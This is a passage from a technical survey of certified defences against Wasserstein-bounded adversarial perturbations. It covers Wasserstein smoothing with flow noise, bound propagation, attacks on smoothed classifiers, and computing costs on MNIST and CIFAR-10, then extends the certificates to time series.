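| down, then right | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| half each way | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| with a loop | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

All four give the same final image. The last one also sends 0.2 of the mass in a full loop around the square, which adds to the L1 norm without changing any pixel. The smallest norm is 0.2, which is also the Wasserstein distance under the L1 ground cost, because 0.1 of the mass moves one step across and one step down.

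Levine and Feizi prove that the two numbers always agree:

$$W(x, x') = \min_{\delta:\; x' = \Delta(x,\delta)} \|\delta\|_1$$

The certificate builds on an earlier result by Ling and Okada, who used flows between neighbouring pixels to compute the Wasserstein distance faster. Under the L1 ground cost, a long move has the same cost as the single steps that make it up, so any transport plan can be rewritten as a flow with the same total cost. If mass crosses between two pixels in both directions, only the difference affects the image, and cancelling the rest can only lower the total. The smallest flow therefore costs no more than the optimal transport plan. It cannot cost less either, because the steps of a flow can be joined into complete moves.

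### Adding noise to the flows

Wasserstein smoothing is randomized smoothing with Laplace noise on the flows. For each noisy copy of an MNIST digit, the defender draws 1,512 random numbers, one for each pair of neighbouring pixels, adds each number to one pixel of its pair and subtracts it from the other. The base classifier then runs on the result. Some pixels may fall below zero, but the certificate still holds because the proof allows any base classifier that accepts such inputs.

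The theorem has the same form as the L1 certificate. Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier outputs class $i$ on a noisy copy of $x$. If

$$p_i(x) \;\ge\; e^{2\sqrt{2}\,\rho/\sigma}\, \max_{j \neq i}\, p_j(x)$$

then class $i$ still has the highest probability on every image within a Wasserstein distance of $\rho$. The proof turns the attack on the image into an attack on a list of flows.

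1. Fix a reference image $u$, for example a uniform grey one. Some flow turns $u$ into $x$. Pick any such flow and call it $\delta_x$.
2. Define a classifier that takes flows as input. It applies the flow to $u$ and passes the resulting image to the base classifier.
3. Take an attacked image $\tilde{x}$ within a distance of $\rho$. The smallest flow from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, called $\delta^*$, has an L1 norm of at most $\rho$. Because flows add up, $\delta_x + \delta^*$ turns $u$ into $\tilde{x}$.
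4. In the flow domain, the original and the attacked image are now two points at an L1 distance of at most $\rho$. The ordinary L1 certificate for Laplace noise applies to them.

The attacked image $\tilde{x}$ can also be described by other flows, some of them far from $\delta_x$. Adding noise to any flow that describes $\tilde{x}$ produces the same noisy images as adding that noise to $\tilde{x}$ directly, so the smoothed classifier's output depends only on the image, and the proof can use whichever flow is closest to $\delta_x$. For the same reason, the defender never has to compute $\delta_x$ or choose a reference image, since both are used only in the proof.

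The theorem covers normalised images, so a deployed classifier must divide each input by the sum of its pixel values before adding noise. Uniform dimming, which defeated the adversarially trained classifier of Wong and colleagues, then has no effect apart from rounding, because the dimmed image and the original are the same after normalisation.

### Diagonal moves and colour

The certificate is for the L1 ground cost, so Levine and Feizi divide their radii by $\sqrt{2}$ to cover attacks that use L2. With only a lower bound $p$ on the top class's probability, the certified radius becomes

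$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{4} \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is $\sqrt{2}$ times the radius of the indirect route at the same $\sigma$ and $p$. Under the L1 ground cost, the factor would be 2. The division is also conservative, because only diagonal moves are shorter under L2 than under L1. The undivided radius would still hold against an attacker who moves mass only along rows and columns.

For colour images, each channel has its own flow and independent noise, and the total distance is the sum over the three channels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,984 pairs of neighbours per channel, or 5,952 in total, and the proof applies to the combined list as long as no mass moves between channels.

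### Why flow noise does less damage

The formula accounts for only part of the gain. The base classifier is also more accurate under flow noise than under pixel noise of the same strength, which raises $p$.

Levine and Feizi illustrate the difference between pixel noise and flow noise with the total brightness of a square patch of $k \times k$ pixels, which might show whether part of a digit passes through the patch. Pixel noise adds $k^2$ independent random numbers to the total, which adds a variance of $k^2\sigma^2$. With flow noise, exchanges between pixels inside the patch leave the total unchanged. Only the $4k$ exchanges across the patch's border affect it, so the added variance is $4k\sigma^2$.

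| Patch | Variance from pixel noise | Variance from flow noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | σ² | 4σ² |
| 4 × 4 | 16σ² | 16σ² |
| 7 × 7 | 49σ² | 28σ² |
| 14 × 14 | 196σ² | 56σ² |

A single pixel is noisier under flow noise because it exchanges mass with four neighbours. The two kinds of noise are equal for a 4 × 4 patch, and flow noise does less damage to larger patches. This is therefore a reason to prefer flow noise only if the classifier relies on features more than four pixels wide, as a digit classifier probably does. A classifier that relies on fine texture could do worse with flow noise.

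The MNIST results fit this explanation. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the base classifier labelled 94.95% of images correctly under flow noise and 89.32% under pixel noise. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the figures were 79.72% and 67.08%. At the lowest noise level, 0.005, both were close to 98%, so neither kind of noise did much damage. Each classifier was trained on the same kind of noise it was tested on.

### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

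Levine and Feizi used 10,000 votes per image to bound the top-class probability at 95% confidence. They report the median certified radius, the largest radius at which at least half of all test images have a certificate for the correct class. The MNIST table compares flow noise with the indirect route. Accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images, in percent.

| σ | Flow noise: accuracy | Flow noise: median radius | Pixel noise: accuracy | Pixel noise: median radius |
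|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71 | 0.0101 | 98.87 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98 | 0.0132 | 97.44 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99 | 0.0095 | 91.11 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22 | 0 | 61.44 | 0 |

The best radius is 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with the indirect route, a ratio of 2.1. When both use a noise level of 0.01, the ratio is 2.5, which is the product of a factor of 1.41 from the formula and 1.76 from the clearer vote.

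A radius of 0.0132 covers every attack that moves up to 1.32% of the image's mass by one pixel, or up to 0.66% by two. The indirect route covers attacks that move up to 0.62% of the mass by one pixel. Shifting the whole digit by one pixel is a Wasserstein distance of 1, about 76 times the larger radius, so neither radius covers even this smallest possible shift.

The CIFAR-10 results are for flow noise only.

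| σ | Accuracy | Base classifier under noise | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.01 | 86.02 | 0.000101 |
| 0.0001 | 83.39 | 82.08 | 0.000179 |
| 0.0002 | 77.57 | 75.46 | 0.000223 |
| 0.0005 | 68.75 | 65.12 | 0.000209 |
| 0.001 | 61.65 | 57.03 | 0.000127 |

At the best radius, the certificate covers attacks that move about 0.022% of an image's mass by one pixel. Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the classifier with the best radius is about 17 points less accurate than the undefended network that Wong and colleagues attacked.

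The MNIST radius is 59 times the CIFAR-10 radius, but most of that gap comes from normalisation, because each radius is relative to the image's total brightness. An average MNIST digit has the brightness of about 100 fully white pixels, so a radius of 0.0132 is equivalent to moving the brightness of about 1.3 white pixels by one pixel. The values of an average CIFAR-10 image add up to about 1,450 on the same scale, so a radius of 0.000223 is equivalent to moving about 0.32 by one pixel, or 82 of the 255 brightness levels in a single colour channel. In absolute brightness, the MNIST certificate covers about four times as much movement as the CIFAR-10 one.

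### What limited these radii

The published medians allow some further arithmetic. With 10,000 unanimous votes and 95% confidence, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.9997, so no image can get a larger radius than

$$\frac{0.005}{4} \ln\frac{0.9997}{0.0003} \approx 0.0101$$

at $\sigma = 0.005$. This equals the reported median. One dissenting vote would have reduced the radius to about 0.0096, so at least half of the test images must have received a unanimous vote. The number of samples set this radius, and the classifier may well be stable much further out. The same is true of the lowest noise level on CIFAR-10, where the cap and the reported median are both 0.000101.

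At higher noise levels, the classifier itself limits the certificate. A median certificate of 0.0132 at $\sigma = 0.01$ implies a bound on $p$ of about 0.995, which allows dozens of votes for other classes in 10,000.

The formula loses some of the radius too, because Levine and Feizi used the ratio condition. The tighter Laplace bound carries over to flows because the proof treats them as an ordinary L1 problem. After division by $\sqrt{2}$ for the L2 ground cost, it gives

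$$\rho = -\frac{\sigma}{2} \ln\big(2(1-p)\big)$$

Each published median determines the bound on $p$ for the median image, and that bound determines the radius the tighter formula would have given. The last two columns below come from this calculation, not from new experiments.

| Dataset | σ | Published median | Implied bound on p | Median with the tighter formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 0.0101 | 0.9997 | 0.0186 |
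| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0132 | 0.995 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 0.0095 | 0.870 | 0.0135 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 0.000101 | 0.9997 | 0.000186 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.000179 | 0.9992 | 0.000323 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 0.000223 | 0.989 | 0.000378 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.000209 | 0.842 | 0.000288 |

With the same networks and votes, the best median rises from 0.0132 to about 0.023 on MNIST and from 0.00022 to about 0.00038 on CIFAR-10. The indirect route's MNIST median also rises, from 0.0062 to about 0.011, so the median with flow noise is still about twice as large.

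At the lowest noise level, $\sigma = 0.005$, increasing the number of votes to 100,000 would raise the radius that the tighter formula allows on MNIST to 0.024 if the votes stayed unanimous, but nobody knows whether they would. Lowering the error rate from 5% to the 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues used would reduce the original cap from 0.0101 to 0.0091.

### Other kinds of noise

The proof requires only that the defender adds Laplace noise to the input and that this noise comes with an L1 certificate. Uniform noise meets both conditions, so it could replace Laplace noise in the flow domain with no new theory.

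Whether uniform noise would help depends on how clear the vote is. If the base classifier were just as accurate under uniform noise of the same standard deviation, the best median on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.00042, slightly above the 0.00038 for Laplace noise with the tighter formula. On MNIST it would be about 0.018, below the 0.023 for Laplace noise, which does better when the vote is almost unanimous. These estimates may be too low, because uniform noise did much better than Laplace noise in the L1 experiments on CIFAR-10.

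Deterministic smoothing is harder to adapt to the flow domain. The proof for additive noise relies on the noisy image being the same whichever flow is used to describe the original image. This step fails for deterministic smoothing because its random thresholds act on the input values, so two flows that describe the same image would produce different noisy images.

The defender could use a fixed rule that picks one flow for each image. The certificate would then hold in full only if the rule gave nearby images flows that are equally close in L1. In one dimension each image has only one flow, so this problem does not arise. In two dimensions, a simple rule will tend to give some nearby images flows that are too far apart. If the rule stretched distances by at most a known factor, the certificate would still hold, but its radius would shrink by that factor. There seems to be no published version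 of deterministic smoothing in the flow domain.

### Better L1 certificates

The indirect route improves whenever L1 certificates do, and on CIFAR-10 it probably now gives better results than those published for flow noise. Levine and Feizi's deterministic method certifies 63.07% of CIFAR-10 test images at an L1 radius of 1.0. Its classifier is 77.85% accurate on clean images, which makes it about as accurate as the flow-noise classifier with the best median radius.

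The L1 radii are in raw pixel values, so a comparison needs a conversion. If the image's values add up to $S$, an L1 radius of $R$ becomes a Wasserstein radius of

$$\rho = \frac{R}{2S}$$

An L1 radius of 1.0 converts to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.00034 for an average total of 1,450. The deterministic classifier certifies roughly 63% of images at this radius, while flow noise certified 50% at 0.00022. With more noise, the deterministic classifier certifies 51.33% of images at an L1 radius of 2.0, which converts to about 0.0007, or three times the best published median. Its clean accuracy at that noise level is 68%.

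Differences in brightness between images are unlikely to reverse the result. An L1 radius of 1.0 converts to less than 0.000223 only if the image's values average more than 0.73, and few photographs are that bright. The conversion assumes that the attacker keeps the total brightness constant, as the corrected Wasserstein ball requires. The training also differs between the two papers, and neither makes this comparison.

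The gain comes from the deterministic method's other advantages, so it doesn't suggest that pixel noise suits the problem better. But a new certificate for moved pixel mass should now have to beat the best converted L1 certificate, and the original flow-noise results no longer do so on CIFAR-10.

### Training the base classifier

A base classifier whose predictions agree more often across noisy copies of an image would get larger radii from any of these formulas. Levine and Feizi trained theirs on noisy images with the ordinary loss. In each pass through the data, every image got one noise draw, shared across its batch. They suggest adversarial training as the next step, following a method that Salman and colleagues developed for smoothed classifiers. That method generates attacks against the smoothed classifier, rather than the base classifier alone, and trains on noisy copies of the attacked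 images.

The method requires a lot of computation. To attack their smoothed classifier, Levine and Feizi averaged the gradient over 128 noisy copies at each step, and each step also needs a projection onto the Wasserstein ball. Training would repeat this process for every batch. The faster and stronger attacks of 2020 should make the method more practical, but no later paper appears to have tried it.

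Another option is to put a denoiser in front of the base classifier. The diffusion models that work well for L2 certificates were trained to remove independent Gaussian noise, but flow noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, so the denoiser would probably need retraining.

Most recent papers with "Wasserstein" in their titles give certificates for attacks on the data distribution, not on the pixel mass of a single image. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) tightens the upper bound on the loss over nearby distributions by using a more exact Lipschitz constant. The method in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* needs only one noisy copy of each image, because it bounds average accuracy and does not have to establish a majority prediction for any single input.

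### Bound propagation through the flows

Flows also remove the obstacle that Wong and colleagues saw in deterministic verification. Wegel and colleagues start from the fact that the image is a fixed reference plus a weighted sum of the flows, $R + A\delta$. A network whose first operation is a weighted sum of pixels can absorb this step. If its first layer has weights $W_1$ and biases $b_1$, the equivalent network on flows has

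$$\tilde{W}_1 = W_1 A, \qquad \tilde{b}_1 = W_1 R + b_1$$

and is otherwise unchanged. Any method that certifies a network against L1 changes can then certify this one, and the resulting radius is a Wasserstein radius for the original network. No noise or voting is involved, so the certificate applies to the network as trained and has no sampling error.

A classifier with two classes and a single layer shows why the bounds stay useful. Let $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of the other. Passing a unit of mass from pixel $i$ to its neighbour $j$ changes $m$ by $w_j - w_i$, so the attacker does best by using the pair of neighbours whose weights differ most. The certified radius is

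$$\rho = \frac{m(x)}{\max_{i \sim j} |w_i - w_j|}$$

where $i \sim j$ means that the two pixels are neighbours. If the margin is 0.002 and no two neighbouring weights differ by more than 0.2, the radius is 0.01. If all the weights are equal, no movement of mass can change the prediction. Separate ranges for each pixel would miss this, because they ignore the fact that mass leaving one pixel has to arrive at another.

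The radius can still be too small, because the best pair of neighbours may have no mass to move. On MNIST most pixels are black, and taking mass from a black pixel would make its value negative. Wegel and colleagues exclude such attacks with the condition $A\delta + R \ge 0$. For one linear classifier and image, this increased the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6. The condition is linear, so verification methods that handle linear constraints can include it. With an exact method, the radius would then equal the true distance to the nearest misclassified image. The upper limit on pixel values is also linear, so a defender could add it too and certify exactly the corrected Wasserstein ball.

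In theory any reference image is valid, but with approximate methods the choice affects the result. Wegel and colleagues certified 100 MNIST images on a three-layer network with six references: two random images, two with all the mass on one pixel, and two actual digits. The average radius hardly changed between references, but the radius for a given image often changed. Each certificate is a valid proof, so they took the largest of the six radii for every image, which improved the results substantially.

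Wegel and colleagues report certified robustness about four times that of Wasserstein smoothing, with a base classifier of similar accuracy, around 98%. This is the largest claimed improvement over the original certificate, but the comparison is brief. They do not say whether they removed the division by $\sqrt{2}$ from the smoothed radii, although their method uses the L1 ground cost. If they did not, matching the ground cost and using the tighter Laplace formula would together raise the smoothed radii by a factor of about 2.5, reducing the advantage to a factor of about 1.6.

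Wegel and colleagues do not claim that their guarantees are better in general. Bound propagation scales very badly with the network's depth, while a smoothing certificate depends only on the votes. Three layers are enough for MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers in these experiments are much deeper. Wegel and colleagues called for larger experiments and tests with other verification methods. No such follow-up seems to have appeared, even though verification tools for L1 changes and linear constraints could apply directly to the flow version of a network.

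## Comparing certified and attacked accuracy at the same radius

Wasserstein smoothing certifies half of the MNIST test images at a radius of 0.0132, but the smoothed classifier may be robust at much larger radii. Attacking the classifier gives an upper bound on its robustness. Levine and Feizi's attack succeeded at a median radius about a hundred times the median certified radius. But they used the early projected Sinkhorn attack, which later proved weak, and they did not measure certified and attacked accuracy at the same radius.

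### Attacking a majority vote

PGD needs a gradient, and a count of votes doesn't provide one. A tiny change to an image usually leaves every vote as it was, so the count gives no hint of which direction is better for the attacker. Levine and Feizi adapted a solution from Salman and colleagues. They replaced each vote with the base classifier's softmax output, a set of class probabilities that add up to 1, and averaged these over noisy copies. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the attacker maximises

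$$L(x) = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_y\big(\Delta(x,\delta_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $s_y$ is the probability that the base classifier gives to the correct class, $\delta_i$ is the $i$-th draw of flow noise, $\Delta$ applies the flow to the image, and $m$ is 128.

Suppose there are two classes and three noisy copies, on which the correct class has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It wins two votes out of three. If a small change to the image lowers the probabilities to 0.88, 0.55 and 0.37, the vote is still two to one, but the correct class's average probability falls from 0.63 to 0.60, which shows that the attack is making progress.

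Each round of the attack has three steps.

1. The attacker computes the gradient of the averaged loss from 128 noisy copies.
2. The attacker moves the image and projects it back onto the Wasserstein ball.
3. The full vote, with 10,000 noisy copies, decides whether the attack has succeeded.

The last step is necessary because the average and the vote can differ. If the base classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every copy, the average is only 0.51 but the vote is unanimous.

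Levine and Feizi counted an abstention as a misclassification. This makes little difference on clean MNIST images, where the classifier abstained on 0.19% of them, but close votes are more common under attack. The vote is also random, and an image that is still classified correctly after every round has been put to a vote up to 200 times, any of which might go wrong by chance. They therefore describe their figures as a lower bound on accuracy under this attack. A better attack could still lower the figures, so they are not a lower bound on robust accuracy.

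Sampling error may also weaken the attack. Projected Sinkhorn uses only the sign of the gradient, so when a pixel's true gradient is close to zero, noise in the 128-sample estimate determines whether the pixel's value goes up or down, and the value changes by as much as it would for a pixel with a large gradient.

### What the attack found

Levine and Feizi attacked the smoothed classifiers with the largest median certificates, which had noise levels of 0.01 on MNIST and 0.0002 on CIFAR-10. They compared these with the undefended and adversarially trained networks that Wong and colleagues released.

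On MNIST, the smoothed classifier was more accurate under attack than the undefended network. It also did better at every radius than two other defences, one that rounds each pixel to black or white and one with provable L-infinity robustness. It was more accurate than adversarial training at small radii but less accurate at large ones. On a random sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, smoothing again did much better than no defence but was less robust than adversarial training.

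Part of the difference at small radii probably comes from clean accuracy. The smoothed MNIST classifier scores 97.98% on clean images and the adversarially trained one 96.95%. On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed, with 77.57% for smoothing and 80.69% for adversarial training.

Certified accuracy was zero at every radius the attack tried on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST attack starts at a radius of 0.3 and increases it by 10% every ten rounds, up to about 2. With 10,000 votes and a noise level of 0.01, the published formula cannot certify any image beyond a radius of 0.0203, even if the vote is unanimous. On CIFAR-10, the attack starts at 0.001, and the largest possible certificate is about 0.0004.

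### How much of the hundredfold gap is real

The true median radius of the smoothed MNIST classifier lies between 0.0132 and roughly 1.3. Levine and Feizi concluded that the field needed better certificates and better attacks. Later work produced some of both, which narrowed the gap.

Some of the gap may arise because the attack records the radius of the ball rather than the distance the image actually moved. Wu and colleagues found that projected Sinkhorn used only about a fifth of the permitted radius. If the same proportion held for the smoothed classifier, a recorded radius of 1.3 would correspond to a misclassified image only about 0.3 from the original. A tester can avoid this error by using a linear program to compute the exact distance between each successful adversarial image and its original.

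Stronger attacks also find misclassified images closer to the original. Against an undefended MNIST network, the attack of Hu and colleagues reduced the average radius needed for misclassification by a factor of 3.3. The reduction was larger for the adversarially trained network, which kept 71% accuracy at a radius of 1.28 under the original attack but fell below 50% under theirs at about 0.1, a radius more than 12 times smaller.

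If the smoothed classifier responded to the stronger attack like either of these networks, the gap would shrink from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 8 to 30. The tighter Laplace formula, which gives a median certificate of about 0.023, would reduce it further, to a factor of 5 to 17. These are rough estimates, since a smoothed classifier may not respond like an ordinary network.

The lead over adversarial training is just as uncertain, and a better attack could widen or narrow it. Dual projection later broke the adversarially trained MNIST classifier, so smoothing had beaten a much weaker defence than anyone realised in 2019. The smoothed classifier had not trained on projected Sinkhorn images, so it could not have overfitted to them and might hold up better. However, the classifier that Wu and colleagues trained against their own attack is much harder to beat.

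Neither Wu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report attacking a smoothed classifier. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* tested Wasserstein smoothing against a newer attack, using heart signals rather than images. It found that smoothing gave some gain in accuracy but limited protection in many cases.

A retest on images would need few new methods, because dual projection and Frank-Wolfe use only the gradient of the loss, and an attacker could give them the gradient averaged over 128 noisy copies of the image. The retest should also include radii below 0.02, where the attack results could be used to check the certificates.

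### A common scale for MNIST

Published results for other attacks and classifiers already allow a partial comparison on MNIST. Its images have a single channel, so the different treatments of colour do not matter. The radii published by Wong and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Levine and Feizi also use the same L2 ground cost and the same normalisation.

Hu and colleagues do not state their ground cost. Whether they used L1 or L2, their attacked accuracies are upper bounds on robust accuracy under L2, because every image within a given Wasserstein radius under L1 is also within that radius under L2.

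The table gives bounds on true robust accuracy in percent. The scaled radius is the radius times 784, the number of pixels.

| Radius | Scaled | Classifier | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0128 | 10 | Smoothed, σ = 0.01 | 50, certificate | 98, clean accuracy |
| 0.0128 | 10 | Trained by Wong and colleagues | 0 | 90, attack by Hu and colleagues |
| 0.0230 | 18 | Smoothed, σ = 0.01 | 50, tighter formula | 98, clean accuracy |
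| 0.0255 | 20 | Trained by Wong and colleagues | 0 | 85, attack by Hu and colleagues |
| 0.1 | 78 | Smoothed, σ = 0.01 | 0 | 98, clean accuracy |
| 0.1 | 78 | Undefended | 0 | 63.4, dual projection |
| 0.1 | 78 | Trained by Wong and colleagues | 0 | 1.1, dual projection |
| 0.1 | 78 | Trained by Wu and colleagues | 0 | 92.6, dual projection |
| 0.128 | 100 | Trained by Hu and colleagues | 0 | 81, their own attack |

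A lower bound of zero means nobody has published a certificate at that radius, but the classifier may still be robust. An upper bound equal to clean accuracy means nobody has published an attack result at or below that radius. The row for the tighter formula uses the recalculated median.

The table leaves out Levine and Feizi's own attack on the smoothed classifier, which they plot as a curve starting at a scaled radius of 235. It also omits the deterministic certificates of Wegel and colleagues, because their comparison with smoothing does not make the ground cost clear.

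At a scaled radius of 10, the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy is between 50% and 98%, and the adversarially trained classifier's is between 0% and 90%. These ranges overlap, so either classifier could be more robust. The share of images certified at 0.0128 may be higher than 50%, because Levine and Feizi report only the median certified radius. If that share were above 90%, the smoothed classifier would be provably more robust at this radius. Showing that the adversarially trained classifier is more robust would require certifying it, because attacks alone leave its lower bound at zero.

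Certifying this network may be feasible, since it has only two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 100 units and an output layer, and bound propagation through the flows has already worked on a three-layer MNIST network. The certificate would be the most useful addition to the table.

Both figures at this radius are also uncertain. Each smoothing certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so two or three of the 50 points could be mistaken. The 90% probably comes from a subset of the test images, and the figure for the full test set may be nearer 87%. The 90% could also be too low, because some of the successful attack images may lie outside the ball. The attack's stopping rule accepts images whose total mass is off by up to 1%, which is large at a radius where the attacker may move only 1.28% of the mass by one pixel.

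At a scaled radius of 78, the certificate no longer shows whether the smoothed classifier is more or less robust than the classifiers trained by Wong and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. Dual projection shows that Wong and colleagues' classifier has almost no robustness at that radius, but it cannot confirm that Wu and colleagues' classifier is robust.

On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues' results cannot be converted to a common scale because they normalise each colour channel separately. Wu and colleagues and Levine and Feizi use matching conventions, but at different radii. Levine and Feizi's smoothed classifier has a robust accuracy between 50% and 78% at a radius of 0.000223. The smallest radius that Wu and colleagues tested was 0.001, where the upper bound on robust accuracy is 76.8% for their own classifier and 30.3% for an undefended one. The certified radius is tiny, but an undefended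 network loses most of its accuracy at about 4.5 times that radius.

### Computing cost

Adversarial training needs most of its computation before deployment, while smoothing needs most of it afterwards. The table counts network runs per image, using Wong and colleagues' settings for adversarial training and Levine and Feizi's for smoothing.

| Task | Adversarial training | Wasserstein smoothing |
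|---|---|---|
| One pass through the training data | up to 51, plus 50 projections | 1 |
| One prediction | 1 | 10,000 |
| One certificate | none available | 11,000 |
| One full attack on MNIST | about 200, plus projections | about 2 million |

Training the smoothed classifier's base network takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Adversarial training with projected Sinkhorn is slow because of the projections. On CIFAR-10, fifty rounds of projection take 30 to 40 seconds per batch of 100 images, or four to six hours for one pass through the 50,000 training images if no attack stops early. The Frank-Wolfe attack needs at most 30 rounds of about 15 inner iterations, and each iteration is 10 to 20 times faster. By the same calculation, one pass would take about four to eight minutes, although the timings come from different graphics cards. Adversarial training has become much more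 practical since 2019, but a smoothed classifier still needs the same number of votes.

Adversarial training may still take less computation overall if the defender expects to make many predictions. Running 50 attack rounds on each of the 60,000 MNIST training images in each of 100 passes would take 300 million gradient computations. If each takes about as long as three ordinary runs of the network, training would take as long as 90,000 smoothed predictions with 10,000 votes each, not counting projections. With 100 votes per prediction, which Cohen and colleagues found workable on ImageNet, it would take as long as 9 million predictions, but the classifier would abstain more often.

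Attacking a smoothed classifier can take more computation than certifying it, although proofs are usually expected to take more. A smoothing certificate takes 11,000 runs of the network. An attack that fails for all 200 rounds takes about 180 times as many, because Levine and Feizi repeated the full vote over 10,000 noisy copies of the image in every round. An attacker could avoid most of this by using a small vote during the search and saving the full vote for images on which the attack appears to succeed. Most of the remaining computation would come from the gradients, which use 128 copies per round, or about 26,000 gradient computations per image over 200 rounds.

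## Certifying time series against Wasserstein-bounded attacks

A Wasserstein certificate is simpler to derive for a time series than for an image. Mass moving along a time series has to pass through every step between its start and its destination, whereas in an image it can take many routes. The flow behind each change to a time series is therefore unique, and the Wasserstein distance becomes the L1 norm of that flow. The harder problem is that a Wasserstein radius loses its usual meaning when a signal takes negative values, as many do.

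### The distance as a difference of running totals

Take a signal $x$ with $n$ non-negative values that add up to 1, and let $X_i$ be the sum of its first $i$ values. An attacked signal $x'$ with the same total has cumulative sums $X'_i$. If the first $i$ steps have lost mass, that mass must have crossed the boundary between step $i$ and step $i+1$, because there is no other way out. The net flow across each boundary, with a positive sign for mass that moves later in time, is therefore

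$$\delta_i = X_i - X'_i$$

and the total cost of the movement is

$$W(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |X_i - X'_i| = \|\delta\|_1$$

Levine and Feizi use the one-dimensional case to introduce their theorem for images, where the distance is the minimum over many possible flows. In one dimension only one flow is possible, so a single pass through the signal gives the exact distance.

A certificate for L1 changes to the cumulative sums is therefore also a certificate for Wasserstein changes to the signal, with the same radius. If the signal may take negative values, the two balls match exactly. Otherwise, the L1 ball also contains cumulative sums that decrease at some point, which would require a negative value in the signal.

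Straight-line distance and grid distance are also the same in one dimension, so the defender doesn't have to divide the radius by $\sqrt{2}$. With Laplace noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on the flows and a lower bound $p$ on the top class's probability, the ratio condition and the tighter bound give

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\ln\big(2(1-p)\big)$$

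### A five-step signal

Suppose an attacker changes a signal with five values as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Attacked | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Cumulative sum, original | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Cumulative sum, attacked | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Flow to the next step | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | none |

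The distance is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. Some mass has moved from step 2 back to step 1, and some has moved forwards to step 5.

To certify the original signal, the defender draws four numbers from a Laplace distribution for each noisy copy, one for each boundary. If the draw is (0.03, −0.02, 0.01, 0.04), the noisy signal is (0.07, 0.25, 0.37, 0.17, 0.14), which still adds up to 1. The base classifier labels many such copies. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.03 and the votes give a lower bound of 0.99 on the top class's probability. The ratio condition then certifies a radius of 0.049, just too small to cover the attack, while the tighter formula certifies 0.083.

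The cumulative sums of a distribution lie between 0 and 1, so the defender could also use the deterministic method that Levine and Feizi developed for L1 changes. For small radii, the method splits the range of each sum at several thresholds spaced $2\lambda$ apart, instead of at most one. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the certified radius would be 0.09.

The method can avoid sampling only when values lie on a finite grid, as pixel values do. Cumulative sums generally don't. With thresholds spaced 0.0001 apart, the defender would have to run the base classifier 2,000 times, and the radius would shrink by up to 0.0001 for each cumulative sum the attacker changes. Nobody seems to have published this version for signals.

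### Which features survive flow noise

Flow noise distorts broad features even less in a signal than in an image. The sum of the values in a window changes only through flows across its two ends, which add a variance of $2\sigma^2$ whatever the window's length. Independent noise on each value adds $k\sigma^2$ for a window of $k$ steps. The two kinds of noise therefore add equal variance at two steps, and flow noise adds a tenth as much at 20. A window at the start or end of the signal has flow across only one end, so flow noise adds only $\sigma^2$ to the variance of its sum.

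Flow noise distorts sharp changes more than independent noise does. The difference between two neighbouring values picks up the noise $2\delta_i - \delta_{i-1} - \delta_{i+1}$, with variance $6\sigma^2$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ for independent noise. A classifier that relies on the steepness of a narrow spike may therefore do worse with flow noise than with independent noise, though one that relies on the area under a broad wave should cope well.

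### Signals with negative values

An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, swings above and below a baseline. Researchers usually test time-series classifiers on the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled signals. According to *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024), contributors had already standardised the archive's first 85 datasets by subtracting each signal's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The values of a standardised signal sum to zero, so a defender cannot turn the signal into a distribution by dividing each value by their sum.

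Seismologists had met the same problem with ground vibrations. Engquist and Yang (2018), in *Seismic Inversion and the Data Normalization for Optimal Transport*, compare several conversions, including one that adds a constant $c$ to every value and then divides by the new total:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i + c}{\sum_j (x_j + c)}$$

If every signal adds up to zero and the defender fixes $c$ in advance, the denominator is always $nc$. The constant cancels when we subtract one signal from another, which leaves

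$$W(\tilde{x},\tilde{x}') = \frac{1}{nc}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |X_i - X'_i|$$

The other option is to skip the conversion and certify the L1 norm of the cumulative sums. By the formula, the two options give the same certificate in different units when the totals are equal and $c$ is fixed.

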